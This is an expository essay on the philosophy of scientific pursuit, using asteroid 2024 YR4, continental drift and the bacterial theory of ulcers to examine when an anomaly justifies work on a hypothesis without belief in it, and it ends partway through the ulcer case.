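# Between Noticing and Believing: When an Anomaly Justifies More Attention but Not Belief

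## What lies between ignoring an anomaly and believing a new hypothesis

Scientists often devote money, staff and scarce instrument time to a hypothesis they think is probably false. Such a hypothesis warrants extra attention and resources but not belief. Philosophers of science have debated, mostly since the 1970s, how this can be rational. Much of the debate depends on distinctions that are easy to miss in everyday talk of "taking an idea seriously".

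In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would miss Earth in December 2032 at about 98%. An international team still requested time on the James Webb Space Telescope and received about four hours from a small reserve for urgent requests, according to the European Space Agency's *Why is asteroid 2024 YR4 important?* (2025). Astronomers have since established that the asteroid poses no significant threat to Earth, and NASA (2026) used new Webb images from February 2026 to rule out a collision with the Moon too. The team did not have to expect an impact to want the observations. Giving them the telescope time was an escalation, a deliberate increase in the observation, money, staff or priority that a hypothesis gets.

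The astronomers had to decide what to believe, what to work on, what to announce and what to do, and these decisions are easy to confuse. They believed that the asteroid would probably miss, but they still worked on its size and orbit. ESA published the odds and warned that a small chance of impact might persist until 2028. Any decision about a response could wait for a better estimate of size, since a 90-metre asteroid is a much greater hazard than a 40-metre one. Evidence alone should settle what to believe, but someone deciding what to work on must also consider how much effort the work will take and what it might reveal. An announcement can frighten or mislead people, and action may be urgent long before anyone is sure.

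The answers do not always come in the same order, either. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave two examples in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* (1962), a chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing, when it should not have, at some distance from his shielded apparatus. He spent seven weeks in the laboratory and announced X-rays only after he had convinced himself that the cause was a new kind of radiation. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann announced their result before they accepted what it implied. In 1939 they reported chemical evidence that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, an element much lighter than the physics of the day allowed. They had split the uranium nucleus, but they wrote that although as chemists they ought to rename the products of the reaction,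 as nuclear chemists they could not bring themselves to "this leap", and that a series of strange accidents might have deceived them.

### Anomalies

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what accepted theory and known sources of error lead one to expect. The definition has to include known sources of error because a strange reading from a thermometer known to stick is expected, and so is not an anomaly. Kuhn's account also emphasises expectations. In it, a discovery begins when researchers recognise that nature has violated the expectations created by their paradigm, which consists of the theories, methods and model solutions they share.

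Karl Popper, who made refutation the centre of scientific method, thought that a single reproducible anomaly should be enough to reject a theory. Kuhn disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that in ordinary periods scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can. He defended the habit in *The Response to Crisis*, a later chapter of Kuhn's book, arguing that every theory worth working with always conflicts with some observations, and that a scientist who stops to examine each conflict "will seldom get significant work done".

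His best example is the Moon. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to Earth, was only half the observed motion. People occasionally proposed changing the law of gravity, but no one took these proposals very seriously. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was sound and that his predecessors had applied the mathematics wrongly. Mercury's orbit also differed from Newtonian predictions, and astronomers waited then too. This time the theory was wrong, and only Einstein's general relativity removed the discrepancy. Even so, Kuhn thought that Mercury had played no part in bringing on the crisis that led to relativity. Astronomers could not tell from the persistence of the two discrepancies which one came from a mathematical error and which would require a new theory of gravity.

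Some anomalies do become the centre of a field's work. Kuhn asked what makes one worth "concerted scrutiny" and answered that there is probably no fully general rule. He offered circumstances instead:

- The anomaly may strike at a fundamental generalisation, as the missing drag of the ether did for physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.
- It may block something of practical importance. Errors in Ptolemy's astronomy mattered for designing calendars and for astrology.
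- New techniques may turn an old vexation into a serious problem, which is what happened to the puzzle of weight changes in chemistry once chemists had learned to handle gases.
- Sheer time can do it, when a discrepancy outlasts generations of attempts to remove it.

Usually more than one of these is present. More and more of the field's leading researchers then work on the problem, and in most cases ordinary methods solve it. If not, they may set it aside for a later generation with better tools, or a rival theory may appear and start a dispute over whether to accept it. Kuhn rightly called his cases "characteristic but scarcely prescriptive", since they show how communities shifted their attention but not whether a given researcher was justified in doing so.

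### Belief, credence and acceptance

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. The philosopher Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes belief as the default background from which people reason and act. On the standard view, belief responds more or less automatically to evidence, and people can't simply choose to believe something because believing it would be useful.

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. An astronomer might have a credence of 0.02 that an asteroid will hit Earth. One natural way to connect credence to justified belief is the Lockean thesis, which holds that someone is justified in believing a claim exactly when it is rational for them to have a credence in it above some threshold, say 0.9. Dellsén describes a difficulty with this thesis in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*.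 If it is rational to have a credence of 0.94 in each of two independent claims, both pass the threshold, but the rational credence that both are true is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, which is below it. A person could then be justified in believing each claim but not in believing that both are true.

Acceptance is more deliberate, and philosophers have meant at least two things by it. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning roughly that everything it implies about observable things is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that acceptance, on this view, also involves committing to a research programme and betting that the theory will account for whatever new phenomena arise. L. Jonathan Cohen, who developed his view in a 1989 paper and a 1992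 book, required less. In the definition that Soter quotes, to accept a claim is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it as a premise. Acceptance in this sense is voluntary, can vary by setting, and requires no particular level of confidence. For example, a lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent while believing he is guilty.

A scientist who expects the next observation to refute a hypothesis cannot accept it in van Fraassen's sense, because she would have to believe that it fits all observations, including future ones. She can still accept it in Cohen's sense if she has a reason to use it as a premise for a while. Cohen's broader notion suits people who have to act before they have the evidence, such as drug regulators or space mission planners.

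### Pursuit and the problem of innovation

Even Cohen's notion goes further than what the astronomers did when they requested Webb time, since they did not plan on the premise that 2024 YR4 would hit. They worked on the possibility, which philosophers call pursuit. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition. To pursue a hypothesis is to work it out: state it as precisely as possible, relate it to other hypotheses, apply it to new areas, draw out its consequences and test them. Achinstein deliberately left out "taking some epistemic stand" on the hypothesis, so a person can pursue it without thinking it even probable.

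A hypothesis that deserves such work is pursuit-worthy, whether or not it deserves belief. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, split pursuit-worthiness into two judgements. A scientist may ask whether she herself should work on a theory, or whether it would be good for the field if somebody did. She can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. She can also think several rival theories worth somebody's time, though it would be much stranger for her to believe all of them.

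The standard distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it comes from Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). In what he called the context of acceptance, scientists choose which of several competing theories to treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they decide which theories to work on, and these are often "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". According to Laudan, a scientist can even alternate between two research traditions that contradict each other.

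Laudan meant his contrast to solve what he and Rachel Laudan later called the problem of innovation. If the standards for accepting a theory are demanding, as they should be, how can it ever be rational to use a new theory, which will have passed fewer tests than its established rivals and be less well worked out? Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, illustrates the problem with chemistry around the time of John Dalton's atomic theory. The reigning theory of elective affinities, on which some elements combine more readily than others, had a century of support and explained many reactions, while atomism faced serious problems. If every chemist had worked only on the better-supported theory, nobody would have gathered the evidence that could strengthen the case for atomism.

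Earlier philosophers had mostly declined to treat this as a question about reasons. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach influentially left the study of how ideas develop to psychologists and historians, and kept for philosophy only the question of whether finished theories are justified. Kuhn saw that scientists often choose a framework more for its future promise than for its past achievement, but in 1962 he wrote that such a decision "can only be made on faith". Laudan wanted to base these decisions on reasons instead.

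Lowering the pass mark for acceptance does not give a workable standard for pursuit, because the established theory would still score highest and nobody would have a reason to prefer the new one. Fischer therefore argues that pursuit needs its own criteria, on which a theory that is not acceptable can outscore one that is. These criteria are disputed, but it seems that a theory can be acceptable without being promising, and promising without being acceptable. David Hilbert's work on the mathematical theory of invariants solved a long-standing problem and more or less closed the subject. Watson and Crick's structure of DNA also solved a long-standing problem, but it opened a field because it suggested how genetic material might be copied.

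Much of this goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote about an "economy of research" decades before Laudan. Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while checking any one of them takes a great deal of time, energy and money. Because researchers cannot test them all, he treated choosing which to test as a problem of using limited resources well.

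### Sigma, p-values and Bayes' rule

Researchers in physics and medicine usually report a number for how surprising an anomaly is. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only known effects are at work. Physicists often convert it into sigma, the number of standard deviations between the result and the expected value on a bell-shaped normal curve. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so 60 heads is 2 sigma above expectation and 65 is 3 sigma above. The probabilities below are one-sided, meaning they count only deviations in one direction.

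| Sigma | One-sided p-value | Roughly one chance in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 740 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million |

It is tempting to read a 3-sigma result as a 99.87% probability that something new is going on. That is a mistake. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that nothing new is going on, and how far the result should raise anyone's credence in a new hypothesis depends also on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

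P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)].

Suppose that a new particle has a 1 in 1,000 probability of existing before the experiment, and that the experiment would yield a result of 3 sigma or more 80% of the time if the particle existed. Among 100,000 such proposed particles, each with its own experiment, 100 exist, and 80 of those produce a 3-sigma result. Of the 99,900 that do not exist, about 135 produce one by chance. So 80 of the 215 positive results are real, and a 3-sigma result warrants a credence of about 37%. The result is good evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the particle exists by nearly 600, but the particle still probably does not exist. With a threshold of 2 sigma, the same calculation gives a credence of about 3%.

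A second, independent 3-sigma result would raise the 37% credence to more than 99%. But independent results are hard to get, and it is hard to be certain that the apparatus is working correctly. Suppose that in one experiment out of a hundred, an unnoticed fault such as a miscalibrated clock produces a 5-sigma signal where there is no particle. Searches for the 99,900 particles that do not exist would then produce about 1,000 false signals, compared with 80 real ones. A 5-sigma result would then warrant a credence of only about 7%, even though the odds in the table against a chance fluctuation of that size are millions to one.

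## Reasons to work on a hypothesis one does not believe: continental drift

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, told a geological meeting in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most geologists thought he was wrong for the next four decades. He was wrong about several things, but the continents do move, by a few centimetres a year. Philosophers who write about pursuit often discuss this case because geologists in the 1920s had little reason to believe Wegener but may still have had good reason to work on his idea.

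### What Wegener was trying to explain

Geologists in 1912 mostly assumed that continents and ocean basins keep their positions, but several observations fitted this badly. The coasts of Africa and South America match. According to the European Geosciences Union, Wegener came across a paper in his university library that listed fossils from opposite sides of the Atlantic, and noticed how alike they were. One of the best examples is *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile whose remains are found only in southern Africa and South America. Folded mountains near Cape Town seem to continue near Buenos Aires. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets scratched the bedrock of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, in some places that now lie in the tropics. Wegener compared this evidence to a torn newspaper, whose pieces probably belong together if their edges fit and the lines of print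 run across the tear.

Geologists already explained the fossils by land bridges that had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. Wegener thought this impossible because of isostasy, the principle that the crust floats in balance on denser material beneath it. A land bridge made of light continental rock could not sink to the ocean floor. The accepted explanation of the fossils therefore conflicted with accepted geophysics, and the remaining possibility was that the continents had separated. Wegener went rather quickly from noticing this conflict to believing in drift. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, he asked, "why should we delay in throwing the old concept overboard?"

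He expanded the talk into articles and then a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* (1915). His hardest question was what could push a continent. He suggested that the Earth's rotation drives continents towards the equator and that tidal forces drag them westwards. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, argued in *The Earth* (1924) that these forces were far too weak. Earthquake waves also showed that the rock beneath the oceans is solid and stiff, and few people could see how a continent would move through it.

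*The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) reports that some prominent German scientists angrily rejected the idea because it threatened their own theories, while others took it up as something to test. British critics soon called it groundless speculation, but *The British Reception of Alfred Wegener's Continental Drift Hypothesis* (2007) also describes scientists who cautiously favoured the idea of moving continents but disputed the details.

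Drift did receive modestly more attention. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington gave Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist who already leaned towards drift, a grant to visit South America and compare its rocks with those he had mapped at home. In 1926 observatories around the world jointly measured their longitudes by radio, which geodesists saw as a way to check for drift. The same year the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium in New York, where the speakers disagreed about Wegener. Most geologists, though, went on mapping and teaching as if the continents stood still. Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* describes drift as a working hypothesis that for decades only a few scientists thought worth attention.

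### The evidence that settled it

New evidence came from rocks that preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they form. In the 1950s researchers in Britain, including Keith Runcorn and Edward Irving, used old rocks to trace the magnetic pole's path relative to each continent. Rocks from Europe and North America gave two different paths for what should have been one pole, but the paths roughly coincided if the continents were moved together to close the Atlantic.

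Evidence from the ocean floor was more persuasive still. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads away on both sides. Continents would ride along with the spreading rock without having to plough through anything. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, reasoned that because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, spreading floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetisation, symmetrical about the ridge.

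The prediction is precise enough to check with arithmetic. The last reversal happened about 0.78 million years ago. If the edge of its stripe lies 35 kilometres from the crest of a ridge, the floor on that side is moving at about 4.5 centimetres a year. At that rate, the mark of an earlier reversal, 2.6 million years ago, should lie about 117 kilometres from the crest. In 1966 a ship's measurements across a ridge in the South Pacific showed symmetrical stripes that fitted a steady rate of about this size. Burns, in *Predictive Networks and the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, argues that geologists changed their minds so quickly in the late 1960s because of predictive successes of this kind. Frankel, in *The Continental Drift Controversy*, counts sixty years of debate.

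Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, warns against the story that evidence simply overcame prejudice. He argues that evidence is always ambiguous, so a controversy ends only when experts also agree. That may well be right about how the debate ended, but it changes little about the 1920s, when geologists had no comparable evidence to agree on.

### Worth pursuing for whom?

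Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber concluded in 2012 that it was rational to pursue continental drift in the first half of the twentieth century, and irrational to dismiss it as unworthy of pursuit. Neither conclusion implies that geologists should have believed it.

Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, offer a template in which it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves a set of goals Z. X can be a theory or what they call an "epistemic object", a supposed constituent of the world such as oxygen or continental drift. People can keep studying an object after they have given up the theory that introduced it. Much of Wegener's theory was false, including the forces he proposed, but the idea of drift survived. The choice of Y matters too, since a field geologist in South Africa with the relevant rocks at hand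 was in a different position from a seismologist in California. A critic of Wegener's forces might consistently have wanted somebody to compare the rocks.

### Cheap tests

Peirce's economy of research starts from the resources needed to test a hypothesis. Daniel McKaughan argued in 2008 that Peirce's "abduction", reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, is a guide to what to try first rather than to what is probably true. On this reading, an unlikely hypothesis can be worth testing early if the test takes few resources, since it can be quickly ruled out if it is false. Peirce also recommended breaking a hypothesis into parts and testing them one at a time, like a good player of Twenty Questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions can separate about a million possibilities (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576) if each question halves those that remain.

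This advice suits drift rather well. Drift raises three separate questions: whether two continents were ever in contact, whether they are still moving, and what moves them. Only the last requires a mechanism. Du Toit's trip addressed past contact and took a passage and some months of fieldwork, and he reported close similarities. Peirce's criteria therefore support doing at least this part of the work, even for a geologist who thought drift very unlikely.

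The easy way to test whether continents are still moving gave misleading results. Wegener compared longitudes that expeditions had measured in Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907 and concluded that the island was moving west by as much as 30 metres a year. The true rate is about two centimetres. Greenland moved less than two metres between 1823 and 1907, while the old method, which relied on observing the Moon, could be wrong by hundreds of metres. Danish surveyors found no such motion when they repeated the measurements by radio in the 1930s. Anyone who took the Greenland figures as decisive would have become too confident in drift and later too confident that it was false. A test has to be sensitive as well as easy, and nobody in the 1920s could detect motion of two centimetres a year.

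### Track record and potential

Laudan proposed instead that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the largest number of significant problems, but that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition that is solving new problems fastest. This standard would justify pursuing Dalton's atomism when it was solving problems quickly but the older chemistry had solved more in total.

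But a new theory has no rate of progress yet. Fischer objects that a theory can progress quickly only if some scientists have already decided to work on it, and Laudan does not say what could have justified their decision. In 1912 drift had hardly any supporters and no record of progress. Laudan's criterion gives no answer for that year, because it specifies only when pursuit is rational, not when it is irrational. By the late 1920s one could try to count the problems drift had solved, but it is unclear how. A matching set of fossils might be one solved problem or fifty, and an opponent who thought that sunken land bridges explained the fossils would not have counted them at all.

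A line of research that few people work on will solve few problems, however good it is. In the 1940s, when only a handful of geologists were still developing drift, a low rate of progress would have been as much a sign of neglect as of a bad idea. If a field uses the rate of progress to decide where to send people, its early choices can look right simply because they determined where people worked.

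In 1976 the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility from its untested fertility. Proven fertility is what the theory has achieved in dealing with anomalies and problems, and it matters for acceptance. Untested fertility is the likelihood that the theory will produce interesting extensions, solve outstanding problems, unify separate areas or open up new ones. Wegener's theory had little proven fertility but apparently a good deal of untested fertility, since it connected fossils, ancient climates and mountain building, which different specialists had studied more or less apart. This potential attracted people to drift. However, McMullin did not explain how to recognise untested fertility, so he had no way to show a geologist who saw none in drift that she was mistaken.

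Laurie Anne Whitt came closer to a usable list of indices of a theory's promise in 1992. Her historical indices are a theory's demonstrated ability to refine its concepts and to extend its empirical successes without ad hoc additions. Her formal indices are features a theory can have from the start, above all its analogies and experimental strategies. For an analogy to be useful, scientists should understand its familiar side well and have firm evidence about that side, the mapping between the two sides should be exact, and some of the comparison should remain unexplored.

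Wegener's picture of light continents floating in denser rock invites comparison with icebergs, whose physics is familiar and undisputed. The comparison is poor, because icebergs move through a liquid and the ocean floor is solid. But its unexplored part was valuable, because wind and currents move icebergs, and one might ask whether anything flows beneath the continents. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactive decay drives slow convection in the solid rock below the crust, and that the moving rock carries continents along. The analogy was not evidence for this, but it gave people what the philosopher Will Fleisher calls an inquisitive reason, which favours inquiry into an idea without making the idea more probable.

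Whitt also thought that a theory becomes more promising when scientists can apply a powerful new instrument or procedure to its problems. In the 1920s, supporters of drift could compare rocks and fossils, as earlier geologists had done. In the 1950s they could also use magnetic methods, so by Whitt's standard the promise of drift rose sharply before most geologists believed it. Fischer thinks indices of this sort are too abstract to guide a particular decision. The 1920s support his view, since a geologist could have granted that drift had a suggestive analogy and some testable consequences and still chosen to continue mapping Nevada.

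### Potential coherence

Šešelja and Straßer tied a theory's promise to coherentism, a general theory of justification on which a belief is justified by how well it fits with one's other beliefs. They adapted Laurence BonJour's version, which assessed coherence by consistency, the density of inferential connections among claims, and explanatory power. In their account, accepting a theory depends on how coherent it is, while pursuing it depends on how coherent it could become. They compare a new theory with a painter's sketch, which cannot compete with finished pictures but may already show that a good picture is possible.

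Drift does well by this standard. A single claim, that the continents had moved, would explain matching fossils and matching rocks, and the theory had links to neighbouring fields such as physics and seismology. The lack of a plausible force counted against it, but Šešelja and Straßer also ask whether a theory has a "programmatic character", meaning a framework that lets scientists work on its problems systematically. Šešelja, in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, finds that drift improved in the 1920s in its explanations, its connections to other fields, and its handling of the mechanism and the conflict with seismology. Holmes's convection currents help explain why. In the early 1930s the Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz also concluded, after expeditions at sea, that convection must occur inside the Earth.

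Šešelja gives a further reason to pursue drift, one that does not require it to be true. Otto Neurath likened scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. She argues that if the ship might sink, it helps to have another one ready, so a science is more robust when somebody is developing alternatives to the accepted theory. Geology in the 1920s could have used such an alternative, since radioactive heat had undermined the old idea that mountains form because the Earth cools and shrinks.

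It is less clear that potential coherence would have persuaded an opponent. Thagard and Nowak, in *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift*, found that Wegener's hypotheses were highly coherent from his own perspective, but that from his opponents' perspective they were incoherent with much general knowledge. People who disagree this much about a theory's current coherence will probably also disagree about its potential coherence. Fischer adds that programmatic character has no counterpart in BonJour's theory, even though it matters a great deal in cases like this one, where a theory faces serious conflicts.

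### Costs and benefits

Economic accounts weigh these considerations against the cost of the work. In the simplest version, which Fischer sets out, a project's pursuit-worthiness is its expected epistemic gain minus its cost. The expected gain is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a geologist in 1923 is deciding whether to compare African and South American rocks or do a routine survey. She thinks the comparison has a 10% chance of eventually leading geologists to accept drift, which she values at 100 units, a 30% chance of leading them to reject it, worth 10, and a 60% chance of leaving the matter open, worth 1. Its expected gain is 10 + 3 + 0.6 = 13.6 units. The survey has a 90% chance of success, worth 8 units, so its expected gain is 7.2. If each project takes effort she values at 5 units, the net gain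 is 8.6 for the comparison and 2.2 for the survey, so she should do the comparison even though she thinks drift will probably fail. A colleague who puts the chance of acceptance at 1% and of rejection at 39% expects a gain of only 5.5 from the comparison, or 0.5 after subtracting the effort, so he should do the survey.

So the economic account can justify work on a hypothesis that one does not believe, but credence still matters. Geologists who disagreed about how improbable drift was could therefore disagree about the expedition. The numbers are also invented, as Fischer says. Knowledge and money have no common unit, and in basic research nobody can list all the outcomes in advance.

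Duerr and Fischer therefore replace the calculation with judgement. They describe the benefits and drawbacks of an idea in terms of theoretical virtues it might come to have, such as empirical adequacy, explanatory power and coherence. Competent scientists compare these prospects, and they must trade one virtue against another in a way that matches their judgements about other cases, especially cases they consider clear. The historian Naomi Oreskes argued in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the missing mechanism does not explain why American geologists rejected drift, partly because geologists had accepted other things, such as the ice ages, before anyone had settled what caused them. Under the consistency requirement, a geologist who had done that could not treat an unknown cause as a fatal objection to Wegener.

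The requirement does not force agreement, though, because one careful geologist might value scope more and another might value consistency with physics more, and each could apply the preference uniformly. At the New York symposium Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at Chicago, passed on a remark that to believe Wegener "we must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". That is a real reason not to believe Wegener, but du Toit could compare two sets of rocks without giving up any of that knowledge.

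The same reasoning applies to hypotheses that come from computers. In *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) argue that a deep learning model's output, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure, can justify work on an idea without justifying belief in it. The output can suggest a plausible or fruitful hypothesis, or simply make the hypothesis easier to investigate. They also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which speed and ease lead scientists to overrate an idea.

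### Instruments that served other purposes

Most of these accounts assess theories, but drift was accepted largely because of instruments, and many of the people who paid for them had other purposes. In 1955 the American survey ship *Pioneer* towed a magnetometer off the Pacific coast and found long magnetic stripes that nobody could explain until 1963. In the 1960s the United States set up a worldwide network of seismographs, largely to detect underground nuclear tests. Seismologists used the records to show that rock on either side of the fractures between ridges slips in the direction that seafloor spreading implies.

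Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, gives three reasons for assessing facilities as well as the theories they might test. There is usually more than one way to investigate a question, one facility can serve several questions, and a facility can lead to questions nobody had asked. The magnetic stripes on the seafloor are a good example of the third reason. A committee that judged the magnetometer only by how promising drift seemed would have badly undervalued it.

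In his 2026 book, Fischer also lists what he calls experimental virtues. A clear signal, precision, directness and broad sensitivity raise an experiment's expected gain, while simplicity and continuity with existing practice keep its cost down. The Greenland measurements were simple and continued an old practice, but their signal was far smaller than the noise. The magnetometer was sensitive to features of the ocean floor that no one was looking for. Fischer notes that planners cannot assign a value to an outcome they have not imagined, and he recommends broad sensitivity as a partial remedy. This seems the best advice available, although it helps little in choosing between two broadly sensitive instruments.

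### Multiple working hypotheses

American geologists had their own method for deciding what to work on. In 1890 Thomas Chamberlin, Rollin's father, published the essay *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*. He worried that a scientist who thinks of an explanation grows fond of it like a parent, looks for facts that support it, and soon has what he called a ruling theory. Calling it a working hypothesis helps only a little, since a single working hypothesis easily turns into a ruling theory.

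Chamberlin's remedy was to work with several hypotheses at once. The investigator lists every reasonable explanation of the phenomenon, works out what each would lead one to observe, and then looks for observations that separate them. The method also helps when several causes act together. Chamberlin's example was the basins of the Great Lakes, which rivers, moving ice and the sinking of the crust might all have helped to shape. A geologist who considers all three can ask how much each contributed, instead of stopping at the first cause that fits. Chamberlin admitted that the method can make people indecisive.

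This method suits rival hypotheses in the middle status because it requires work on each and forbids premature belief in any. Drift seems to have been a natural candidate for such work, but according to Oreskes, American geologists instead used the method as a standard that Wegener had failed to meet. He argued like an advocate for one explanation. Edward Berry, a palaeontologist at Johns Hopkins University, complained in the symposium volume of "a selective search through the literature for corroborative evidence". In the early 1930s the Americans Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis developed an alternative in which narrow strips of land had joined the continents, and many geologists thought that this removed the need for drift. Willis called drift a fairy tale in the title of a 1944 article.

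Berry's complaint had some force, as the Greenland figures show. But it was a complaint about Wegener, and the method is supposed to protect a science from any one person's bias by having people develop the rival hypotheses as well. If drift's champion was biased, somebody less attached to the hypothesis should have developed it properly. Chester Longwell, a geologist at Yale, was closer to the spirit of the method in 1926, when he wrote that drift in its general form "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas".

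### Is any of this more than taste?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought it was a mistake to ask for reasons in advance, because researchers can only find out how a theory will perform by working on it. Nothing could guarantee its performance before they start.

In 2022 Jamie Shaw developed this worry into an equivalence principle, which says that scientists can treat all research proposals as equally viable routes to success and that choosing among them is a matter of taste. He limits the principle to what he calls luxury science, which has no deadline set by practical or moral needs, and exempts urgent science such as vaccine research in a pandemic. He draws on studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, measured for instance by citations. He argues that reviewers can predict success to some degree within about five years, but not over longer periods.

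Drift was a luxury in this sense. Nobody in 1925 needed an answer by 1930, and the answer took some forty years.

Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines of its own. If a line of work shows no promise for too long, people leave it, skills disappear, and results that might only have come late may never come. The history of drift supports him, since the hypothesis depended on a few people, such as Holmes and du Toit, when it had little support. He also suggests that applied research is more predictable because it has a well-defined need, rather than a deadline. Both points seem right, but they don't refute Shaw's argument. Deadlines show that scientists need criteria, but Shaw claims that they have none that work over long periods, and his evidence on reviewers still stands. A better answer may be that the equivalence principle is too strong for the kind of choice du Toit's backers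 faced. They only had to see that comparing rocks across the Atlantic would be informative in the next few years, without predicting the developments of 1966, and Shaw thinks prediction is possible over a few years.

Because drift turned out to be real, hindsight makes it too easy to call its supporters far-sighted and to find criteria that support that judgment. Šešelja and colleagues note that a historian can apply the methodological standards of the period or, where she sees bias in them, corrected ones. She should at least say which she is using. Pellegrini has continued to dispute the rationalist account of the debate, in a reply to Weber and Šešelja's defence of it.

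One safeguard is to apply the criteria to a hypothesis that failed. In the 1950s the Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey argued that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding, and Bruce Heezen, who was mapping the Atlantic floor, favoured expansion for a time. The idea explained the fit of the coasts and the mid-ocean ridges, and geologists could test it by estimating the Earth's ancient radius from magnetised rocks. Most of the criteria above would have justified some work on it. It was wrong, because ocean floor sinks back into the interior about as fast as it forms. Criteria for pursuit ought to justify work on some false ideas, and criteria that picked out only drift would look fitted to the outcome.

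### How to criticise a pursuit

Research can be criticized even if pursuit requires so little. DiMarco and Khalifa (2021), in *Sins of Inquiry*, treat pursuits as practices governed by norms for asking and answering questions. They call these norms apokritic, after a Greek word for answering, and hold that a criticism alleges that somebody has broken one. As Fischer describes their account, an obligation says that if a question has a certain valuable feature, some scientists who are able to pursue it should do so. A prohibition says that if a question has a certain defect, no scientist should pursue it. Other considerations can override either.

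The two forms are asymmetrical. To defend work on drift, one needed to show only that *some* geologists should do it, such as those with access to the rocks of the southern continents, whereas to prohibit it one needed a defect that counted against everybody's research. Berry's complaint about selective use of evidence did not identify such a defect, because an investigator can correct this fault. Jeffreys's objection from weak forces might have identified one if he had shown that no force could move a continent, but he had shown only that Wegener's forces could not.

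Fischer's main worry is that the norms may be too general or too specific. A rule that covers only extreme cases, such as a pandemic, leaves most choices open, while detailed rules will conflict and require some way to decide which one prevails. For drift, a general norm was enough to answer those who wanted nobody to work on the hypothesis, but the Carnegie Institution could not have used that norm to decide whether du Toit's trip was a better use of the money than the next application.

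## Is the middle status more than a low probability? The bacterial theory of ulcers

Du Toit's backers could pay for his voyage without believing in drift. The simplest account of their attitude is that they gave drift a low probability and thought the trip worth the money. Some philosophers think a researcher also needs a further attitude, such as a commitment to the hypothesis or a deliberate suspension of judgement. The theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers is a good case for comparing these views, because in the 1980s both people who were sure of it and people who thought it absurd worked on it.

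### What Warren and Marshall had seen

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the stomach or in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a biopsy from a patient with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. This was an anomaly, since most doctors thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. Barry Marshall, a doctor in training, joined him in 1981. Warren and Marshall's *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis* (1983), a pair of letters to *The Lancet*, reported that Warren had found the bacteria in 135 specimens. They were almost always there when the lining showed active inflammation, and rare when it showed none. The bacteria show up poorly with the standard stain but well with a silver stain.

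In his letter, Marshall wrote that nobody had yet proved that the bacteria cause disease, but that their association with inflammation was "highly suspicious". He added that they might play a part in ulcers and stomach cancer. Warren, in his own letter, asked others to investigate.

By then Marshall and Warren had also examined 100 patients, as they describe in *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis* (1984). They took biopsies from intact tissue away from any ulcer, and separate departments coded the results before a statistician combined them. They found the bacteria in 58 patients, including 38 of the 40 with active inflammation and 2 of the 31 with no inflammation. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them too, according to Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997). If the bacteria had nothing to do with duodenal ulcers, the chance that all 13 would be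 among the 58 carriers would be less than 1 in 2,000.

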